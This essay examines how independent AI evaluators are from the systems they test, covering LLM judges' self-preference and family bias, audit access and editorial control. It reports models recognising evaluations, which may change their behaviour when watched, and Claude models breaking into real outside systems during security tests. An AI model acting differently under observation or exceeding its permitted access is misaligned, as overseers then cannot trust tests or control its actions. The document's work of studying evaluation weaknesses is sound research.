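# How much independence an evaluator needs from the system it evaluates

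## What independence means and how a failure comes to be missed

Evaluators test an AI system before a company releases it, and often afterwards. They measure what the system can do, look for harmful or unreliable behaviour, and check whether its safeguards hold. An evaluator may be a team inside the company, an outside organisation, a government body or another AI model. It is independent to the extent that its verdict does not depend on the system under test or on the people who build and sell it. Independence can make a verdict more credible to outsiders without making it more accurate, so it is worth asking of each tie between evaluator and system whether removing it would reveal more faults.

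OpenAI made HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and uses one of its own models to grade other OpenAI models on it. The company built the test with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The test consists of 5,000 realistic medical conversations and some 48,000 criteria for a good reply. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades each reply by marking every criterion as met or not met. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-120b and published a HealthBench score for it from the same grader. The score was 53.0% at the lowest of three reasoning settings, a figure that *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on clinical language models, reproduces.

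That arrangement does not mean the score is wrong. But suppose, for illustration, that gpt-oss-120b has a serious fault and fails to send patients with a certain set of symptoms to hospital. How could everyone who reads the score miss it?

### Where a fault drops out

A missed failure is a fault in the system that the evaluation did not find, did not report, or reported as harmless. The definition is broad because an evaluation can miss a fault at several stages, for a different reason at each.

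A failure can be missed because of how someone chose what to test. If none of the 5,000 conversations describes a patient with those symptoms, even an impartial grader will not catch the fault. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes several ways that safety tests can be poorly chosen. A biology test may measure general knowledge of microbes when the worry is whether someone could make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may reward puzzle-solving more than real attacks. Some tests are too easy to give warning, and others are too hard to detect a danger already within reach. The UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, lists freedom from conflicts of interest in choosing which risks to test as one advantage of independent evaluation. But in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system of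 outside assessment could still overlook the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than people.

A test can include the right conversation and still miss a fault, because the faulty behaviour may not appear during the test. A model's replies can change with small differences in wording or with the temperature setting, which controls how random they are. Testers therefore also use red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail so that they find its faults before others do. A red-teamer might hide the alarming symptom in a long, cheerful message, or play a patient who insists that it is nothing.

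Models that recognise a test make this stage harder. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measures such recognition with tools that read a model's internal states. A judge model then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. As cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, against 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave outside a test. Independence may not help much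 here, since an outside laboratory's test can look just as artificial as the developer's.

If the faulty reply does appear, the grader must still recognise it as faulty. Few organisations can pay people to read tens of thousands of replies, so the grader is usually an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI models. The judge receives the conversation, the reply and some instructions, and returns a verdict. If it marks the criterion "advises urgent care" as met when the reply only hints at seeing a doctor some time, the fault is scored as a success. The verdict can also be biased when the judge is the same model as the one it grades, or comes from the same family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5 rated its own HealthBench answers about 4 points higher than a panel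 of judges did.

Reporting can also hide a failure. A reader who learns that a model scored 53% cannot tell whether it lost the other 47 points on tone or on emergencies. Someone may deliberately soften or withhold a negative finding, and public information rarely lets a reader check for this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

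Finally, someone has to act on what evaluators find. A fault that they find and honestly report is no longer a missed failure, but the people it could harm are no better off if the company releases the model unchanged. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that even a much closer form of outside testing "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in decisions. Outsiders often find it hard to tell how much weight the findings carry. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that outside evaluators' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions, which could mean anything from the power to block a launch to a brief mention.

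### Who does the evaluating

Internal evaluation is testing by the staff of the company that builds the system. It accounts for much of the testing that the public reads about. Anthropic, for example, ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Third-party evaluation is testing or review by an organisation that the developer does not own or run. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* distinguishes three kinds, which are independent evaluations of particular risks, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field. Outsiders who only review methods do not run the model, so they cannot catch errors that emerge only in testing, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes.

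Sources also differ on who counts as a third party. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of red-teamers "second party", and associates third-party work with a much wider group of users, journalists, researchers and well-meaning hackers. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, counts governments among third parties. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also reflects a real difference between evaluators whom the developer invites and people who report a fault uninvited.

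An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. The idea gained support in September 2026, when heads of leading AI companies endorsed it and more than a hundred researchers and organisation leaders signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories ask companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators.

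Any of these evaluators may use an LLM judge for part of the work. A university laboratory with no link to OpenAI could test an OpenAI model and use another OpenAI model as the judge. Knowing that the laboratory is outside the company would then not help us much in judging how independent the verdict was.

### Five kinds of independence

Much of the confusion about independence arises because the word has several meanings. An evaluator can be fully independent in one sense and not at all independent in another.

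An evaluator has independence of authorship when it isn't judging its own work. An LLM that grades its own answers lacks this independence, and so does an engineer who tests a safeguard she wrote. With models, the typical result is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good output from another model.

Independence of lineage means that the evaluator and the system share no model family and no training data. When GPT-4.1 graded answers from gpt-oss-120b, it had independence of authorship because it had not written them, but both models come from OpenAI. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of shared lineage. A judge from each of four families of openly available models compared pairs of answers from all four families, but never saw its own output. On average, judges favored answers from their own family 55.1%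 of the time, while other judges favored those answers 48.3% of the time. Many comparisons cannot separate lineage from authorship this cleanly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked eight answers and placed the two from their own family 1.27 places closer to the top than outside judges did. But the judge had written one of those two answers itself, so the figure combines bias toward its family with bias toward its own output. Models from different companies can also share lineage. If a developer trains its system on text written by another company's model, and that model later judges the system, the resulting bias is called preference leakage.

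Independence of error means not making the same mistakes. Statisticians call errors correlated when two evaluators are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. A model's history can establish its authorship and sometimes its lineage, but checking for independence of error requires comparing the evaluators' results. Judges from unrelated companies may share a bias. Awuni and colleagues showed their judges every pair of answers in both orders, and across the panel the answer that came first won 77.8% of the time. To the extent that judges share this bias, adding one from another company repeats the error. Human evaluators can have correlated errors too. An internal tester and an outside one who both trained from the same handbook may well overlook the same fault, in which case the second tester doesn't help find it.

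Financial and career independence concerns what the evaluator stands to gain or lose. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critique of the evaluation sector's ties to industry, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a hypothetical man who evaluates his sister's AI company. During the evaluation she offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity, and he worries that he will lose both the job and future invitations if his review is anything short of glowing. The offer changes how hard he wants to look and what he is willing to write down, though not his ability to spot problems. This sort of tie is therefore dangerous mainly when evaluators choose tests and write reports, and less so when a program does the scoring.

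Editorial control is the power to decide what an evaluation report concludes and whether it is published. It differs from a redaction right, which lets a developer remove confidential information from the evaluator's text. In practice, the boundary between them depends on who decides what counts as confidential.

METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows that an evaluator can be more independent in one way than in another. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worked under an unpaid agreement, so no fee from Anthropic depended on the result. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR could therefore refuse wording it disliked, but it did not have sole control of the text. Readers of the published summary cannot tell what Anthropic changed, if anything.

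### Access and expertise

Access and expertise also strongly affect what an evaluator finds. Both often come up in discussions of independence, but neither is a form of it. Access is what the developer lets the evaluator see and use, including the model, its training records, its safeguards and the developer's staff. Expertise is knowing what to look for. A company's own safety team usually has more of both than any outsider, but it depends on the company for its wages. A journalist with an ordinary account may have no ties to the developer and still have no way of seeing the fault. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter therefore makes access equal to that of highly privileged employees a separate condition from independence.

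Independence should be distinguished from access and expertise because it can conflict with both. The developer grants deep access and can decline to renew it, so an evaluator who will need it next year has a motive to stay on good terms with the developer. Expertise raises a similar problem, since many of the people who understand the most capable systems learned about them by working on them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise, and they also want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. Both demands are reasonable, but cooling-off periods reduce the number of experts available to audit, at least temporarily.

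Less access does not make an evaluation better. METR based its observations about Mythos 5.2 on some information from Anthropic and on access through the API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. It refers readers to a later assessment, which drew on much more internal information, for a broader view of how far AI has automated research at Anthropic.

### Why nobody knows how many faults go missing

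In principle one could compare arrangements by their miss rate:

miss rate = real faults that the evaluation missed ÷ all real faults in the system

The denominator, the total number of faults in the system, is hard to determine because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers work around this in several ways, all imperfect.

One way to measure how often a judge misses failures is to use tasks with a gold label, a verdict that researchers can treat as correct. Pombal and colleagues used tasks that a program can check, such as writing without commas or writing code that must pass certain tests. They could then count how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it, which gives the judge's miss rate. If answers fail 200 criteria and the judge passes 30 of them, it has missed 15%. This rate covers only faults that the tasks brought out and the test checked for.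 It also comes from the kind of task where an LLM judge is least necessary, because a program can check the answers.

For medical advice or good writing, the gold label usually has to come from people, and people disagree. Awuni and colleagues had three graduate-level researchers compare 400 pairs of answers, dropped one researcher for failing preset quality criteria, and found that the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Physicians do not do much better. On a large set of HealthBench verdicts, *MeditronFO* reports that individual physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, scored 0.698. When a model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, their labels can no longer clearly show which of its remaining disagreements with them are mistakes.

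Researchers can also use a panel of models to produce the gold labels, as Pombal and colleagues did to obtain the 4-point figure for GPT-5. Any blind spot the models share then affects the labels. Their panel of five included gpt-oss-120b, a relative of GPT-5, and they note that a panel that includes every model family understates the bias.

Another approach is to wait for missed faults to surface later, though this gives only a minimum count. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. That search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, and in August, while assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass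 had flagged. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is mildly reassuring, because the scan recovered every known case. But all four came from tests by the same partner and involved the same misconfiguration, so recovering them is only weak evidence that the scan would catch other kinds of fault. The reviewer was also a model from the family under review.

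The remaining option is to compare evaluators and study where they differ. This needs no gold label, but a disagreement shows only that at least one evaluator is wrong, and evaluators that agree may both be wrong. For example, although Gemma-4-31B comes from outside OpenAI, it scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher on the full test than the score OpenAI had published from GPT-4.1, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest part. Gemma may overlook faults that GPT-4.1 catches, or GPT-4.1 may fail answers that deserve to pass. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same grader has marked them all.

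## Models judging their own answers

A model that judges its own text lacks independence of authorship. Developers sometimes arrange this on purpose, for instance when they have a model criticise its own draft before revising it, or when they train a model on its own scores. It also happens by accident when a benchmark uses one popular model to grade every entry, including its own. The judge may overlook faults in its own work that it would have caught in someone else's. How often this happens is hard to establish, because a judge may also choose its own answer when that answer is better, or when it cannot tell which is better and guesses.

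### Recognition and preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles, with human-written summaries, from each of two collections and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 summarise the same articles. They then showed each model pairs of unlabelled summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. In one prompt they asked which summary the model had written, and in a separate prompt which was better. Models often pick an answer for its position, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4 changed its choice in 25% of cases when the order changed, and Llama 2 in 89%.

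GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could tell its own from others with 73.5% accuracy. To test whether recognition and preference were linked, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Both passed 90% accuracy after 500 examples, and their preference for their own summaries rose almost linearly with their ability to recognise them. Judges on average slightly preferred the summaries from before training, so the stronger self-preference was not simply due to better summaries. When the researchers swapped the source labels on one of two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that now carried their own label. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2.

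*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* describes this only as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference. A reader commenting on the forum version of the paper offers a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the judge to recognise its own text. To evaluate an answer, a judge must in effect answer the question itself and compare. Two runs of the same model are more likely to agree than two different models, so the judge will mark its own answer correct more often, much as people would if they marked their own exams.

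Panickssery and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection, which is that if GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2, it ought to prefer its own. Their evidence against this is indirect. Suppose that GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's in 70% of cases, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's in 60%. Because these figures add up to more than 100%, each model must prefer its own summary on some of the same articles, and they cannot both be right. The real scores also added up to more than 100%, so some of the preference is undeserved. The scores are not enough to determine how much, or which model is wrong.

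### Separating bias from merit

Measuring how much of a judge's preference for its own answers is undeserved requires a gold label for each comparison, meaning a trusted verdict on which answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took its gold labels from the combined votes of three models unrelated to the ones being tested. It defined bias as the share of wins a judge gives itself minus the share it gets under the gold labels. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B. Its share under the gold labels was 54.5%, so if anything it underrated its own answers. Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%, so comparing the two judges without gold labels would have made Qwen look slightly biased towards itself.

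Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start from the same subtraction and then break the result into parts. Their self-preference score is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer, and the true win rate is the share of comparisons in which its answer really is the better one:

bias = self-preference score − true win rate

A judge can vote for its own answer when that answer is worse, which gives it undeserved votes. It can also vote against its own answer when that answer is better, which withholds deserved ones. If *w* is the true win rate, *b* the probability that the judge votes for itself when its answer is better, and *u* the same probability when its answer is worse, then:

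bias = (1 − *w*) × *u* − *w* × (1 − *b*)

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and it votes for itself with probability 0.9 when its answer is better and 0.4 when its answer is worse. Its undeserved votes for itself come to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of comparisons, and the deserved votes it withholds come to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the bias is 0.10. Subtracting the 60% of comparisons in which its answer is better from the 70% in which it votes for itself gives the same result.

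For missed failures, though, the relevant measure is *u*. This judge picks its own answer in 40% of the cases where the rival's is better. If it voted for its own answer only about 73% of the time when that answer was better, the withheld votes would rise to 0.16 and the bias would fall to zero. The judge would still pick its own answer in 40% of the cases where the rival's is better, so a bias of zero does not make a judge safe to use on its own work.

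### How much of the preference is about authorship

A judge may vote for its own bad answer because it favors its own work, or because the question is too hard for it to tell good answers from bad. The effect of this uncertainty is easy to underestimate. Chen and colleagues measured a bias of 41.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model they paired with Llama-3.1-70B. Roytburg and colleagues reexamined this pairing and found that when the tiny model's answer was worse, it still voted for that answer 49.8% of the time, about the rate expected from random voting. Its answers are usually worse than the much larger model's, so random voting alone can produce a large apparent bias.

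Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. For each question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's, they looked for a different model whose answer had also lost to that rival, substituted that answer for the judge's own, and asked the judge to compare again. The question is equally hard and the substituted answer is still the worse one, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to favour. Any difference between the two votes is the effect of authorship. If the judge in the worked example votes for the other model's bad answer with probability 0.35, against 0.40 for its own, authorship adds only 0.05 to its error rate. Of the 0.16 in undeserved votes, 0.14 would also have gone to another model's bad answer.

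They applied the control to data from four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery et al. and Chen et al., with 37,448 comparisons in all. Uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant, and in 44% of the experiments the effect of authorship was zero or negative. The share explained by uncertainty varied widely between judges, however. Some judges voted for the other model's bad answer more often than for their own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and raises the average. For the judges with the largest remaining bias, the control explained only about half to two-thirds of the measured self-preference. The table lists several of these cases, with GPT-4 for contrast.

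| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer | Number of worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General knowledge | 67.6% | +17.1 points | 66 |
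| Qwen2.5-72B | Programming | 25.8% | +10.3 points | 45 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

The larger Qwen2.5 models stand out because they remained biased on several kinds of task. Strong models produce few wrong answers to test, so some of these figures rest on small samples, with only 20 cases for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics. Still, the pattern suggests that better models don't necessarily judge themselves more fairly. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They gave 20 models pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, so that a fair judge would have no reason to favour its own, and found that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so.

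The control also helps test whether a judge favors its own answers simply because it agrees with their conclusions. In one check, Roytburg and colleagues kept only replacement answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's own. If agreement fully explained the preference, the judge should have voted for these as often as for its own answers. But Qwen2.5-32B voted for its own answers more often by 11.8 points, averaged over mathematics, programming and general knowledge, compared with 11.6 points when all replacements were included. That judge seems to favor something in its own text other than the conclusion.

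The negative figure for GPT-4 deserves less weight, even though it comes from one of the article collections in the original 2024 study. GPT-5, a later model from the same company, judged which summaries were worse. The control also ensures only that GPT-4's summary and its replacement are both worse than the rival's, which for summaries leaves a lot of room for one to be better than the other. Some of the replacements came from DeepSeek-V3, a newer model than GPT-4, and may have been better than GPT-4's summaries.

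These results should not reassure anyone who relies on a model to check its own work, because a judge that picks the worse answer 40% of the time makes those mistakes whoever wrote the answers. The control does change the remedy. Using an unrelated judge removes only the error that comes from authorship, which is usually the smaller part. To remove the rest, the new judge must also be better at answering the questions.

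### A stronger effect in medicine

Newer models answering medical questions show a larger and more uniform preference. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, researchers had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a clinical search platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared the place a judge gave its own answer with the average place the other seven judges gave that same answer:

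answer rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own judge

A model's bias is how many places higher it ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the others put the answer fourth on average and the model puts it second, the bias is 2. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model isn't counted as biased just for ranking a good answer highly. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, and its bias was 0.97 places. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of competitors, but still placed it 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

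All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria hardly changed it. The models showed a smaller bias, of 0.53 to 0.62 places, when they ranked simulated consultations with patients.

The study doesn't control for judges' uncertainty, but its rankings allow a rough check. Random mistakes push an answer towards the middle of the ranking, so an uncertain judge would appear to favour its own weak answers and underrate its own strong ones. This may explain part of the result for the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked last. But Claude Opus 5 had the strongest answers and still ranked them higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, although its answers ranked near the middle, where random mistakes should roughly cancel out. Random mistakes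 are therefore a poor explanation for these two judges' bias.

A better explanation is that the model repeats its reasoning. If GPT-5.6 Sol recommends a drug because it misreads the evidence, it will probably make the same mistake when it ranks the recommendation. Alternatively, the other judges could be wrong. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared, so the 1.22-place difference measures disagreement with other models, and nobody yet knows how many clinical mistakes the judges missed.

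### Why the results differ by task

At the other extreme, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no detectable preference among models for their own drafts. The study collected drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word, and produced for each draft one edit that a program confirmed as a fix. The model that had written the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from another family made the same decision without that conversation history. Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good fixes, and the outside models rejected 20.4%.

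If the difference is real, author models were slightly more open to correction, but the margin of error includes zero. Guey and Bougault caution that they could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, and they tested only mid-tier models. Their comparison also depends heavily on the choice of outside model, because rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% among outside models but stayed close to 15% among author models.

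Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference can persist even when a program can check the answer. They compared how often a judge passes its own failures with how often it passes those of unrelated models. On simple instructions that a program can check, the ratio was close to 1 for most judges, and only two showed a statistically significant preference. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. A model that is good at programming fails mainly the hard tests, so difficulty probably accounts for part of that ratio, but Pombal and colleagues report that judges still favoured themselves after they controlled for difficulty.

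It seems to matter whether the judge can easily see the fault, not whether a program can. A forbidden comma is easy to spot. A judge that cannot run a piece of code has to work through its logic to see that it will fail a test, and a model that went wrong while writing the code may well go wrong in the same place while reading it. Medical advice is harder still because the judge may have to weigh several defensible answers. Guey and Bougault's task was easier than most because the judge saw the specific correction and only had to accept it.

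Self-preference also depends on the form of the question. Pombal and colleagues found much more of it when judges compared two answers side by side than when they scored one answer or checked it against a list. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A developer looking only at the scores would have concluded that Terra underrated its own answers.

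A model is not always the most generous judge of its own work. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that a model scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of three other judges. Unrelated judges disagreed far more. GPT-4o-mini scored one Qwen model's summaries 13 to 16 points above the consensus, and gpt-oss-120b scored them 10 to 15 points below it. The study tested only one model on its own work and had no human ratings to show which judge was right, but it suggests that choosing an outside judge at random can introduce a larger error than it removes.

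### Whether the proposed remedies work

In the medical study, hiding who wrote each answer did not reduce the judges' bias toward their own answers. On the same 200 questions, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and slightly lower, at 1.15 places, with names shown.

Explicit labels can still bias a judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having ten models choose 20 story elements each from a fixed list of 200, so that the choices carried no trace of a model's writing style. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference vanished once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and set aside two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own than when told it was another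 model's, whoever had really made it. This seems to conflict with the medical result, possibly because the medical judges saw product names, which a model may not reliably connect with itself. Hiding authorship takes almost no effort and is worth doing, but it cannot remove a preference that the judge gets from the text.

A further step is to disguise the text. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about long passages and had them judge pairs of answers in which only one was correct. Replacing just two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. They then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer so that both would have the same style. This increased the preference, though they had expected it to shrink further. Without differences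 in style, the judge seemed to choose whichever answer it agreed with, which on these questions was the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues had more success when a third model rewrote both answers. The bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting is riskier in safety testing than in a contest between chatbots, because the rewriter may remove the fault. It could, for example, turn a vague warning about chest pain into a clear one.

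Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict gives mixed results. Controlling for uncertainty, Roytburg and colleagues found that the authorship effect fell from 23.3 points to 9.7 for Llama-3.3-70B on general knowledge, but rose from slightly below zero to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B in mathematics, perhaps because the judge repeats its original mistake when it reasons. Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from greater reasoning effort on simple instructions. Having judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, looks more promising. Yang and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

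Gold labels can be used to measure a judge's bias, though not to reduce it, if the labels are good enough. The labels that Chen and colleagues took from three models matched human choices on 74 of 100 samples. One model received 66% of the wins under these labels and 63% under human labels. That 3-point gap is larger than the 2.1-point bias that the study reports for Qwen2.5-14B, so small biases measured this way mean little. Human labels are better but far more expensive. Yang and colleagues reported a cost of $77.81 for having two models score their answers, and estimated that human scoring would cost $5,000 to $7,500. A sensible compromise is to have people label a sample that includes plenty of the judge's own failures, and count how many of those failures the judge passes.

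### Which failures self-preference hides

A model judging its own answers is most likely to miss faults it would commit again, such as a mistaken fact, a flawed step in a proof, or a bug that looks like correct code. It can also miss faults on soft criteria. On the medical test HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, and more on criteria that deduct points for bad behaviour than on those that reward good behaviour. GPT-5 was about one and a half times as likely to pass its own failures there as to pass those of unrelated models. A model should therefore not be left to grade whether its own reply failed to send a patient to hospital.

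Self-preference does much less to hide an obvious fault, and it cannot hide one from a program that runs the code or counts the words. It also has no bearing on faults that the test never exposes. In comparisons, it can also cause false alarms, when a judge marks down a competitor's sound answer for a fault that is not there. This misleads whoever is choosing between the models, but it does not cause a failure to be missed.

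## Judges that share a model family or training data with what they grade

A simple way to stop a model from grading its own answers is to have another model from the same family grade them, but the two models still share a lineage. Developers usually build models in a family on similar designs and overlapping training data, so the judge may favour the same phrasing and accept the same bad arguments as the model it grades.

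A judge can become more accurate when another model from its own family reviews its verdicts. In one experiment in *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B correctly judged 66.5% of factual cases that came with a misleading appeal to authority. Adding a Qwen auditor raised the figure to 74.0%. But an auditor from another family did better than the Qwen auditor on three of the four kinds of misleading cue.

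### Holding the candidate fixed

Family preference is a judge's tendency to rate output from its own model family higher than judges from other families rate the same output. Measuring it without comparing against those other judges produces badly wrong results.

Awuni and colleagues took answers to 194 prompts from four families of open models (Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which makes 194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments. A judge's support for a family is the family's average score from that judge, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

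The obvious test takes one judge and compares its support for its own family with its support for the others:

naive score = judge's support for its own family − its average support for the other three

The naive bias score is the support a judge gives its own family minus the average support it gives the others. It mixes bias with answer strength, because even an impartial judge would give more support to a family with stronger answers. Across the four families, the score has a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the others 0.460, and its score of +0.160 makes it look heavily biased, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501, and its score of −0.004 makes it look fair, although Yi's answers were the weakest and an impartial judge would have given them less support than the rest.

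The better test keeps the answers the same and changes the judge:

family lift = support from a family's own judge − average support from the other three judges

The other judges gave Qwen 0.544 and Yi only 0.421, so each has a lift of 0.076. The Yi judge was as partial as the Qwen judge, but the naive score didn't show this because Yi's answers were weaker.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Family lift | Naive score |
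|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

The average lift is 6.7 percentage points. All four lifts are statistically significant, and a repeat with smaller judges at full numerical precision gave an average of 6.6 points. To test whether a family's own judge was detecting real quality that the others missed, Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to their statistical model for the answers on which two annotators agreed. The family effect did not shrink. However, the annotators agreed only moderately well, so the human verdicts cannot rule out smaller differences in quality.

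The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. A judge that ignored order and picked its preferred answer with probability *p* each time would reverse itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%, so random variation cannot explain the Gemma figure. The Gemma judge was mostly choosing whichever answer came first. They count a reversed pair as a tie, which cancels the effect of position but also removes any family preference on that pair. Among pairs with a stable verdict the lift was 0.211, although a large share of those pairs came from the Qwen judge, which reversed least. Without the Qwen judge, the overall lift falls from 0.067 to 0.037.

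Even a lift of this size can change which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel, with one judge from each family, to panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome changed in 18.5% of comparisons. I would not attribute all of that to family preference, because removing one family from the balanced panel also changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. But rankings are often close. In a snapshot of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.09 points.

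All four families date from 2024, and the largest judge had 72 billion parameters, so these models are much weaker than the ones companies now use as judges. The prompts were open-ended and in English. The study included no closed models, code or mathematics.

### Why familiar text may score higher

A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, so a judge's probabilities, when they are accessible, can be used to measure how predictable an answer is to that judge. Awuni and colleagues did this for the first 400 characters of every answer. The geometric mean probability per piece was about one half when the text came from the judge's own family and about one quarter when it came from other families.

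When they adjusted for quality, style and length, sharing a family raised the odds of a judge's support by about 35%. When they also adjusted for predictability, the increase was about 12%. On the log-odds scale, the effect shrank by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

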